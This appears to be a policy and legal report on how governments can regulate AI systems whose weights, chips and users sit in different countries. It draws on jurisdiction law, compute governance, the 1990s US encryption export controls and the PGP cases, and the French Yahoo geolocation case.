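# Governing AI when the model weights, the computing hardware and the users are in different countries

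## What a government can reach when an AI system is spread over several countries

An artificial intelligence (AI) system often spans several countries. A company may design it in one, train it on computers in a second and offer it to people in dozens of others. Each state makes its own laws, and its officials normally have no power to search a building, seize property or arrest anyone beyond its borders. To regulate such a system, a government therefore has to find some part of it, or some person connected with it, that it can act on.

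A lever is a point at which a government can impose and enforce a rule. Location-based levers depend on where a thing is or where someone ships it, as with an export licence for a computer chip. Person-based levers depend on who a company or individual is, for instance where a firm's parent company has its headquarters. User-based levers depend on who uses a service or where they use it. A government may have all of these levers over an AI system, or only one.

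### The parts of an AI system and who controls them

A developer trains an AI model by feeding data through large numbers of specialised chips, which adjust a very long list of numbers until the model does its task well. That list is the model weights, a file that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run a model.

A few companies dominate the supply chain for the hardware. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides the chain into four steps: companies design the chips, fabricate and package them, install them to provide compute, and use that compute to develop or deploy AI. Nvidia, a US company, leads the design step, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates fabrication. In 2024, ASML of the Netherlands was the only producer of the photolithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon)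 that the most advanced chips require. Design was still concentrated in 2026, when Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent.

After the sale, the chips sit in a data centre, where a cloud company or other compute provider rents out their capacity. The data centre and the provider can belong to different countries. According to Fishman, four US companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) hold over 70 percent of the world's cloud market, which they serve from data centres in many places. Most countries have none of these data centres. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the cloud regions, or local clusters of data centres, of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. They found 101 regions with AI chips, in only 30 countries, and 49 of them were in China and the United States. The count is three years old and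 excludes private clusters, so it is a poor guide to today's ranking, but many governments clearly have no data centre to regulate.

The developer decides whether to publish the weights. If it keeps them on servers that it owns or rents and lets people use the model over the internet, the model is hosted. The developer then handles every request and can refuse service to a person or a whole country. If it publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and other people can download, copy and run it without contacting the developer again. Users are often businesses that build a model into their own products, so another company may stand between the developer and the person typing the question.

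### Making a rule, judging under it and enforcing it

In law, jurisdiction is a state's lawful power over people and their conduct. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman 2007), an encyclopedia entry on international law, distinguishes the power to make rules, the power to judge breaches of them and the power to impose consequences by force, such as loss of liberty or property. The third is called enforcement jurisdiction. The Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of the law, defines it as a state's authority "to exercise its power to compel compliance with law" (quoted in Ryngaert 2021, *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*).

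A state's powers to make laws, decide cases and enforce rulings have different limits. A parliament can pass a law about models that foreigners train abroad, and a court may hear a case under that law and impose a fine. But to collect the fine, the state needs a bank account, an office or a person that its own officials can reach, or help from a foreign government.

The classic case on this limit arose from a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, which broke in two and sank. Eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore to give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested that only French courts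 could try him, and the two governments put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

In 1927 the Court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it. But within its own territory, a state may apply its laws and courts to people, property and acts abroad unless a specific rule forbids it. The Court found no rule against prosecuting Demons.

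According to France, the Turkish court in the Lotus case had relied on Article 6 of the Turkish penal code, which covered foreigners who committed serious offences against Turkish subjects abroad, but only if the police arrested them in Turkey. If the Lotus had sailed to Marseille instead, Article 6 would not have applied to Demons, and no Turkish officer could have gone to France to arrest him.

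Parts of the judgment now carry less weight. Oxman notes that later treaties on the law of the sea did not adopt its result for collisions, and that lawyers still disagree about whether a state may legislate unless a rule forbids it or must first have a recognised ground. On either view, the state must show a sufficient connection with the matter. The territorial limit on enforcement is much less disputed, and when a state tries to enforce its law on foreign soil, the question of the other state's consent still arises.

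### Territory, nationality and effects

States usually base a claim to make rules on a connection such as territory or nationality. The territorial basis covers all persons, property and activities within a state's borders. The nationality basis covers a state's citizens and companies wherever they act.

Nationality is less simple for companies than for people. As Oxman explains, many common law countries look to the place of incorporation, and many civil law countries look to the place where the company has its seat. For some purposes, a state may also treat a company as its national because the people who control it are there. Several states can therefore claim the same company. Control is the weakest of these links in at least one setting. The International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium bring a claim on behalf of a company incorporated in Canada, although most of its shareholders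 were Belgian.

Under the effects basis, a state can regulate conduct abroad that causes harm at home. In the Lotus case, the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated as equivalent to Turkish territory. The American formula requires a "substantial effect", according to the Restatement (Fourth) text reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page from an open legal casebook. A sunken ship is an easy case, but according to Oxman, most of the controversy concerns economic effects and the spread of information, because one act can affect a great many states, and material on the internet potentially affects all of them.

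A legal link that lets a state claim authority over conduct abroad is often called a jurisdictional hook, and some hooks are weak. Ryngaert asks whether a foreign payment has a genuine connection with the United States merely because it clears in dollars through an American bank account. A similar doubt arises over a chip designed by an American company, made in a Taiwanese factory and now held in a Malaysian data centre.

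### Where practical control comes from

A government may have legal authority over a technology but little power to change how people use it. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called that power regulability and argued that it depends on a system's design. His example in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* is TCP/IP, the basic set of internet protocols, which moves data between networks without identifying the sender or the kind of content. Both gaps make it harder to trace and regulate what people do.

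Lessig (1999), in *The Limits in Open Code*, also considered who controls the software. The French government reportedly asked Netscape, an American browser company, to alter the encryption in its browser so that French authorities could read protected transactions. Netscape had already released the browser's source code, the human-readable form of the program, so any user who disliked a French version could spot the change and replace the altered component. Before the release, Lessig argued, users would have found such a change much harder to identify and disable. He thought governments could still regulate a good deal of online behaviour even on open software if, for example, most people carried digital certificates that proved who they were.

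Like open source code, open model weights can be changed by anyone who holds them, without the developer's help. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) mentions the standard method, fine-tuning, which turns a released model into a custom version. But nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, so a hidden feature that would be noticed in the code of Netscape's browser might escape notice in a set of weights.

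Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that states can gain control through the networks that connect companies across borders. These networks tend to concentrate around hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks built it to save money and time, but a state with authority over such a hub can use it against others. The state can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut off an adversary, which they call the chokepoint effect.

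To exploit a network's hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic laws and agencies suited to the job. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States could exploit it fully only with the agreement of its European allies. The United States did have jurisdiction over the big internet companies and could make them hand over information without asking any ally, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's exclusion from the internet. Farrell and Newman also exclude ordinary commodity markets from their account, since a buyer with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure doesn't depend on a hub.

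AI chips come closer to the hub pattern than most goods do. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models:

- It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a supplier can withhold.
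- It is quantifiable, because engineers can measure how many operations a chip performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms, and sometimes a single one, at several of the key steps.

These properties apply to large quantities of compute, and they may fade as researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less. Heim and colleagues think how much this matters depends on what a government fears. If it is worried about whoever has the most capable model, controlling compute remains effective for as long as bigger training runs keep producing better models. If it is worried about a fixed level of ability, such as competence at a particular dangerous task, the number of people who can afford to reach that level grows every year. Their post summarises a report by nineteen people, several of them employees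 of the AI developer OpenAI, and they say it is healthy to suspect bias for that reason.

### A worked example

Suppose a company headquartered in China trains a large language model on US-designed chips, which it rents in a Malaysian data centre run by a Singapore company. The Chinese company then publishes the weights on a website that an American firm runs from the United States. People and businesses in Germany download and use the weights.

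Five states have some connection with this system. The table shows how the general grounds of jurisdiction apply to each of them, but not whether their current laws use those grounds.

| State | Within its territory | Companies it can claim by nationality | What it might claim through effects or another hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The developer's offices, staff and money | The developer, including for what it does in Malaysia | Harm in China from versions that others make of the model |
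| Malaysia | The building, the chips, the power supply and the training run | Any Malaysian subsidiary of the operator | Harm in Malaysia from the finished model |
| Singapore | The operator's head office, managers and accounts | The operator, including for what it does in Malaysia | Harm in Singapore from the finished model |
| United States | The chip designer and the website that holds the weights | The chip designer and the firm behind the website | The chips after export, because of their American design |
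| Germany | The users, their computers and the copies on them | German businesses that build on the model | The developer's conduct abroad, if it does substantial harm in Germany |

The table lists the operator under two states, which could give it contradictory orders about the same customer. The European Union holds part of Germany's power to make rules because, as Oxman notes, member states have transferred much of their lawmaking to it. The table omits Taiwan and the Netherlands, although the chips could not exist without TSMC's factories and ASML's machines.

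The connections also apply at different times. The connection through the American chip designer applies before the hardware leaves for Malaysia, and the one through the data centre applies during the training run. Once a German user has saved the weights on her own machine, she can run the model without dealing with the developer, the operator or the website again. If the model were hosted instead, each of her requests would go to a server under the developer's control.

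### Four test questions

A state's power to enforce its rules depends partly on whether it can reach a person or asset involved. In 1926, Turkey could act against a ship's officer because he had come ashore. A government dealing with a foreign AI developer could act against a local subsidiary, a shipment of chips still in port or money in a domestic bank. Wanting to keep selling in a country can also give a company a reason to obey, even where officials could not force it to.

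A state that can cut off a supply still has to consider whether the target can replace it. Fishman compares two Chinese exports, medical masks and rare earths. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and shops ran out when Beijing held back supplies. American factories then quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year of the outbreak. Rare earths, a group of metals that China refines almost alone, are much harder to replace because a new mine typically takes nine years to start production. A state's leverage can also prompt others to develop substitutes. European governments have begun to fund alternatives to American cloud services because they worry that Washington might one day exploit its companies' hold on the market.

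A big data centre is hard to hide, and its operator knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much internet traffic. Heim and colleagues point out that an observer can often use such records to distinguish training a model from serving it to users, without looking at the customer's data. Copying a file of model weights leaves much less to observe, so violations are harder to detect. Closer monitoring also has drawbacks, and Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the checking, how the checkers would keep the information secure and whether collecting it would violate privacy or expose trade secrets.

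A rule against one dangerous project can also stop lawful research, trade and private use that nobody meant to prevent. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, which Heim and colleagues put at about a hundredth of the compute used for models like GPT-4. A compute limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Some of the loss may also fall on the country that makes the rule. Fishman cites an estimate that a 25 percent US tariff on Canadian goods would cost Americans about $700 per household, and the Trump administration eventually exempted the vast majority of Canadian imports from it.

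## United States export controls on encryption, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can read it. For most of the 1990s, the United States required a licence to send strong encryption software abroad. The rule was based on location, since it took effect when the software left the country. Programs, like model weights, are files that people can copy at almost no cost. The controls affected companies that sold software very differently from people who gave it away.

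### How software became a munition

Under American export law, the State Department licenses munitions and the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. After the Second World War, governments bought nearly all serious encryption equipment, so officials put the whole field on the Munitions List. According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), encryption stayed there long after banks and computer networks had begun to need it. Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in protecting its foreign sales.

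Munitions status was a poor fit for ordinary software. Each export needed its own licence, which named the product and the customer, but a company that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer would be. Approval could take weeks or months. The State Department could also refuse a sale even when the buyer could easily get something similar from another country, because munitions law did not require it to consider foreign supply. It took advice on encryption from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

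The NSA's first concern was academic research on cryptography. In the late 1970s, an NSA employee warned a professional institute that a planned talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography might break export law. The talk went ahead after the university's lawyers reviewed the matter, as the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) recounts. The NSA eventually settled on a voluntary scheme that let academics send it papers before publication, and it asked for few changes. Diffie and Landau argue that the government then saw it could still influence which products companies built, even if it could not control what researchers published. Export licences were its main tool because no federal law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States.

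### Forty bits and two editions

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, agreed on a faster route for exporting products that used either of two approved RSA algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits. If an algorithm has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

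Diffie and Landau estimate that a 1992 personal computer could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key this way in about a month, which works out to about 420,000 keys per second. The table applies the same speed to longer keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all on one such computer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 month |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | About 5,500 years |
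| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 2.6 × 10^25 years |

Ten thousand of these computers could try every 40-bit key in just over four minutes. A machine a trillion times faster than the 1992 computer would need about 26 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. The 56-bit row shows the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977. American companies therefore generally could not export encryption as strong as their government had recommended for commercial use fifteen years earlier.

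Weak encryption with 40-bit keys would have made it much harder for the NSA to pick out messages worth recording if even a few percent of the world's traffic had carried it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select each message. Diffie and Landau point out that when few people encrypt, an encrypted message stands out and the agency can store it for later.

The limit applied only to exports, so a company could sell one edition at home and a weaker one abroad. Netscape sold a domestic edition of its browser with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. But a second edition cost money to build, had to work with the first, and showed foreign customers that they were getting the inferior product. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and many companies decided that domestic demand for stronger security did not justify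 the expense. They sold the exportable version to everyone, so the controls weakened products inside the United States too.

### How PGP spread abroad

In June 1991, someone posted a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, had written it to protect email. It used well-known techniques and keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread around the world. Throughout the investigation that followed, Zimmermann maintained that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

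PGP also left the United States as a printed book. In March 1994 the State Department decided that *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with many pages of encryption code, did not need a munitions licence. MIT Press then published PGP's source code in a typeface that was easy to scan. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, because the State Department had not ruled on it. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) remarked that international book distributors seemed to ignore this. Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, was rebuilding PGP 2.6.1 from the printed pages.

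Activists did this again on a larger scale in 1997. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that they bought the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totalling 6,000 pages, took it to Norway and scanned it. The scanned code appeared on a University of Oslo website in August. The same code had already appeared on a Dutch site, but nobody had claimed that it had left the United States legally, according to IEEE's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997). Foreign users could therefore already get the program, and the months of scanning gave them a copy with a better claim to be lawful.

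The government's investigation of Zimmermann lasted three years. On 11 January 1996, federal prosecutors told his lawyer that they would not charge him over the 1991 posting, according to *News Release* (Dubois, 1996). They gave no reason. Speaking to the *Wall Street Journal*, William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, warned people "against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (quoted in a mailing list post by McCullagh, 1996).

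Diffie and Landau suspect that the MIT Press book made a prosecution awkward, since the government had let a publisher sell the same code in print. Reinhold (1999), in *Strong Cryptography*, thought that investigators could not establish who had exported the program. Both explanations are guesses, but on either one, prosecutors had a problem that they would not have had with a company shipping boxed software under its own name. A conviction would have punished Zimmermann but would not have removed PGP from any foreign computer.

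### Is code speech?

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Three people sued over the encryption rules on this ground. All three cases concerned source code, which a program called a compiler turns into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

Philip Karn had asked the State Department about Schneier's book and, after it cleared the book, about a diskette with the same code. Officials classified the diskette as a defence article. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey assumed that the code was speech but upheld the restriction. He reasoned that the government was concerned with what the diskette could do for foreign intelligence targets and was not trying to suppress an idea. Karn argued that foreigners could already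 get the algorithms from the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which a court should not decide. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, because Karn conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle, which filled fewer than four printed pages. It was partly a political argument about the export rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common tool that turns data into a short fingerprint. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around any such function. The State Department told Bernstein he needed a licence to export his academic paper, his source code and his plain-English instructions. It later dropped that requirement for the paper.

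In May 1999, a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein by two votes to one. In *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) compared cryptographers' use of source code with mathematicians' use of equations. She argued that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that its usefulness to a computer does not change this. The licensing system therefore restrained speech, and it was unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court to review their decisions. She called the holding narrow and expressed no opinion on object code. Judge Nelson dissented, writing that source code was mainly a tool because most people wanted it to encrypt their messages and had no interest in reading it.

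Fletcher's opinion stood for less than five months. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it on 30 September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first. In February 2000, the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code.

The ruling that survived came from a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter that contained encryption code, but said he might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (April 2000), Judge Boyce Martin held for a unanimous appeals court that the First Amendment protects source code. But he added that national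 security could outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

By the end of 2000, one federal appeals court had firmly established that source code is speech, but no appeals court ruling that struck down the export controls remained in force. The courts in these cases had also not decided whether a file that only a machine can read has the same protection. That question matters for model weights because Fletcher and Martin both relied on programmers' use of source code to explain ideas to each other, and nobody uses weights that way.

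### The retreat

In 1993 the government offered stronger encryption in exchange for access to the keys. It proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while federal agencies held a spare key. Nearly everyone who submitted written comments opposed the plan, and few customers bought the chip after the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in 1994.

In 1996 a National Research Council committee, which Congress had asked to study the subject, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and critics of the government's policy had expected the committee to support that policy because it included many former officials. The committee said that companies should be able to export products with 56-bit DES easily, and it favoured loosening the controls step by step rather than abolishing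 them.

Late that year, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The move changed less in practice than it might suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the Commerce Department's usual rules on foreign availability did not apply to encryption, and that the Justice Department gained a vote on policy. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to retrieve the key. In September 1998, before the two years had passed, the administration dropped that requirement for 56-bit exports.

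The United States also tried to get other countries to adopt similar controls. In December 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to control mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member could decide how to apply the agreement, and Germany announced the following June that it would support strong encryption, including for export. By then European governments had learned of Echelon, an American-led interception network that many Europeans suspected was used for commercial spying. Diffie and Landau think this gave those governments a strong reason to want encryption that the NSA could not read.

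A bill to relax the controls gathered 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half its members. It was heading for a vote in September 1999 when Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. This left the administration with more power to revise the rules later than it would have had under a new law.

Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Authors could post open source code on the web if they notified the government. Sales of other products to private companies faced few limits, but sales to foreign governments could still require a licence. Diffie and Landau note in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that Microsoft could export Windows NT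 with strong encryption, while custom-built telephone switches remained controlled. National telephone networks were the NSA's main targets, and the agency approved the changes. In July the administration relaxed the rules further for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, after the EU ended most of its own controls on trade with close partners.

### Did the controls fail?

The usual verdict is that the export controls failed. Reinhold, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called them futile and listed websites with links to strong encryption, which any drug dealer or hostile government could download.

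The best count of foreign encryption products came from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), which found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22 percent more than in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used algorithms stronger than DES, and 512 foreign companies made or distributed encryption products. Hoffman presented the results to Congress in June 1999, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* later said that the work had arguably helped to change the rules.

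The survey shows that a determined buyer had plenty of choice, but it counted products, not users, so an obscure Swiss encryption device counted as much as a program installed on millions of computers. The advocacy group Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the research, although the team published its full list for others to check. The Commerce Department and the NSA, which had the opposite interest, found in an earlier study in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets. They also found that some foreign products were weaker than advertised, and that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving security.

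Reinhold, too, believed that the controls had affected ordinary software. He complained that fear of the export rules had led mass-market companies to ignore security, and that even the American nuclear weapons laboratories ran commercial operating systems without adequate protection. If he was right, the controls had a large effect, but much of the harm fell on the United States.

Diffie and Landau reach the opposite conclusion from Reinhold. They believe the controls prevented the widespread use of encryption for forty of the fifty years in which the United States relied on them. Above all, the NSA needed most ordinary traffic to stay readable, and this depended on the default settings of popular products. A spy or a criminal could install PGP, but most people used whatever came with their computer. In January 1996, a group of prominent cryptographers recommended keys of at least 75 bits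 for protection against serious attackers. Most American companies could not freely export retail products that met that standard until four years later.

It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Diffie and Landau acknowledge that encryption was also difficult to build into communication systems and required heavy spending before enough people used it to make it worthwhile. We cannot observe what would have happened without the export rules, so we cannot separate these causes. But the effect of the rules is clear at least for the weak international editions, because the companies that made them already knew how to make strong ones.

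The cost to American business is also uncertain. A widely cited estimate put losses to the US economy at between $37 billion and $96 billion over five years, a broad range that mainly reflects how little anyone knew. The history of Brokat, a German firm, gives a better idea of how the damage occurred. Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. A committee that advised the US government reported that by 1998 Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most 10 percent of its revenue, so American companies had lost sales of much more than encryption.

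### Weak encryption that outlasted the rules

Some of the harm appeared fifteen years after the controls had largely ended. When a browser opens a secure connection, it first agrees with the web server on a method of encryption. In the 1990s, engineers built weak "export-grade" options into the standard protocol so that American servers could connect to international browsers. Companies no longer needed these options after 2000, but many servers still accepted them.

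In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for an export-grade key. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted this weak key, which they had never asked for. It was a 512-bit RSA public key, and public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above to be equally strong. The attacker could break it in several hours with about $100 of rented cloud computing, then read or change the traffic. University of Michigan scans found that 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when the attack became public.

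Logjam followed in May and used the same trick against Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on a key. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. Many servers used the same few 512-bit numbers, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and then break individual connections in about a minute. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

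These percentages measure the share of servers that accepted weak keys, not how many people were attacked. An attacker also had to intercept the connection, and FREAK worked only with certain browsers. But the flaws exposed Americans as well as foreigners, years after the government had stopped asking anyone to use export-grade keys.

### What carries over to AI

The controls were effective against companies with revenue at stake. Software companies were easy to identify and find, and they depended on foreign sales, so most obeyed without being prosecuted. But once copies of the encryption program PGP were abroad, foreign programmers could improve and distribute it without help from its author or anyone else in the United States. Open-source software made this even easier. Diffie and Landau observe that if an open-source operating system left the country without encryption, programmers elsewhere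 could add it.

A published file of model weights shares these features of PGP, and a government cannot use an export rule to recall the copies. The rule may still work before publication, because the developer is usually an identifiable company with other business to lose. Such a company could obey an order not to publish, as software companies obeyed the 40-bit limit.

Weights are harder to replace than PGP, however. Zimmermann built PGP from published algorithms, and a competent programmer in another country could have written an equivalent on a home computer. Building a rival to the most capable AI models requires a large training run, so keeping a model's weights private can deny others something they cannot quickly make themselves. Anyone who obtains the weights of a very large model also needs powerful hardware to run it, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer.

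Much less of the PGP story applies to chips. Like the computer hardware that the United States controlled during the Cold War, each chip has to be made in a factory, so smugglers can move chips across a border but cannot copy them. Hosted models differ from PGP because the company running them can shut users out, which Zimmermann never could. Anthropic still had that ability when the US government issued its order to the company in June 2026.

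## French law against an American website: the Yahoo case and its successors

The encryption rules covered exports from the United States, but other governments worried about material entering their own countries. By the mid-1990s, anyone with a modem could read a page that was legal where its author lived but illegal where the reader lived. Lawyers disagreed about whether the reader's government could do much about it.

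### Does territorial law work online?

Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that it does not. In their account, law depends on geography in four ways, and the internet was undoing all of them:

- A government can control what happens on its territory. But messages crossed borders in volumes that no customs service could inspect, and a determined user could make her connection appear to come from another country.
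- People near an activity usually feel its effects most. But a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does.
- A local population normally has the best claim to set the rules for its own area. No population has a better claim than any other to a page that the whole world can open.
- A traveller who crosses a border knows that new rules apply, whereas a web user seldom knows where the server is.

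Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the right to regulate gambling on a foreign web page because a Minnesotan could open it. Johnson and Post wrote that, on that reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies' sites, and every web page would be subject to every country's law at once. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, which people enter knowingly through a screen and a password, and letting its users and system operators make the rules. They argued that governments should defer to those rules, as they often defer to each other's laws, unless the rules harmed the vital interests of people who never went online.

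Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied that everyone who takes part in an online transaction or is harmed by it is in some country. Courts had handled cross-border harm for decades. When London reinsurers agreed among themselves not to sell certain cover to American insurers, they broke no English law, but the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to them because of the effects in the United States. Goldsmith accepted that online communities could choose their own rules wherever the law lets people do so by contract. But an outsider defamed in a chat room has never agreed to its rules, and criminal law applies whether or not people consent to it.

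He answered the worry that every country's laws would apply at once by pointing to the territorial limit on enforcement. Tobago could pass a law for the whole world, but it could enforce that law only against people and assets on the island, people it could extradite, and people against whom a foreign court would enforce its judgments. Extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries, and courts often refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with their own public policy. Most website owners therefore had little to fear from most countries.

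That answer raises the opposite objection, that a publisher can move out of reach. Goldsmith replied that a government can still act on users, internet providers and banks at home, which makes the forbidden material harder to get. He saw no reason to demand better compliance with internet law than with the drinking age, which some fifteen-year-olds evade by using fake identity cards to get into bars. He also expected websites to get better at telling where their visitors were. A newspaper publisher is liable wherever she distributes because she can choose where to distribute, and he thought a website owner would soon be in the same position. He argued that regulating the internet was feasible and legitimate, but did not claim that it was wise.

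Much of this dispute depended on the factual question of whether internet addresses were tied to physical places. Johnson and Post said there was no necessary connection. If they were right, a website could obey a strict country's law only by following it everywhere.

### A manager in Germany

In December 1995 the Bavarian Justice Ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service with an office, staff and servers in Germany, for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe blocked the groups for all its customers worldwide, because its technology at the time could not block them only in Germany.

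Goldsmith stressed what happened next, which critics of national regulation often left out. CompuServe gave its German customers software that let them block the groups, and began looking for a way to filter the groups only in Germany. Prosecutors then indicted the head of its German subsidiary, Felix Somm, alleging that the company had failed to install such a filter. A Munich court convicted him in 1998 and gave him a suspended prison sentence, but an appeal court acquitted him the following year. At about the time of the indictment, the German parliament made access providers liable only if they knew of illegal content and failed to use "technically possible and reasonable" means to block it.

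As with Lieutenant Demons of the Lotus, the state could prosecute Somm because he was on its territory. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but not a manager's prison sentence. The weakness of prosecuting local managers is that they may have little say over what the parent company does with its servers.

### Seventy percent, or ninety

In 2000, users of Yahoo's American website, yahoo.com, were auctioning hundreds of Nazi objects. Displaying such objects is a crime in France. Yahoo's French subsidiary ran a separate site that followed French law, but anyone in France could visit yahoo.com instead.

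The League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA), a French association, wrote to Yahoo's headquarters in California on 5 April and gave the company eight days to stop the auctions. LICRA sued in Paris after only five days, and the French Union of Jewish Students soon joined the case. On 22 May, Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make it impossible for people in France to reach the auctions or any other page on yahoo.com that defended Nazism or denied its crimes.

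Yahoo objected that it ran the site from American servers for American users, that the First Amendment would prevent enforcement in the United States, and that no technology could do what the judge wanted. Gomez put the technical question to three experts, including Vinton Cerf, who had helped design TCP/IP.

County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces the experts' findings. Each access provider holds blocks of internet addresses and lends an address to each customer who connects. Anyone who knows which blocks belong to French providers can infer that a visitor is probably in France, a technique called geolocation. The trade association of French access providers told the experts that 20.57 percent of connections used addresses that nobody could identify as French, and that its members served 87 percent of home users. Multiplying the remaining 79.43 percent by 87 percent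 gives 69 percent of home users who could be identified as French, and the experts estimated 70. The calculation is cautious because it counts all customers of other providers as unidentifiable.

The misses had several causes. Customers of AOL, a large American provider, appeared to be in Virginia, where the network AOL used had its headquarters. Staff of big companies often appeared to be wherever their employer's private network joined the internet. Some people used "anonymizer" sites to hide their address.

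Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, suggested asking visitors with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality on their honour. They thought this and geolocation together would catch nearly 90 percent. About two-thirds of the people geolocation missed would have to answer truthfully to reach that figure, and the order contains no evidence that so many would. Cerf objected that users could lie, and asked why people all over the world should have to answer a question that only a French court had required.

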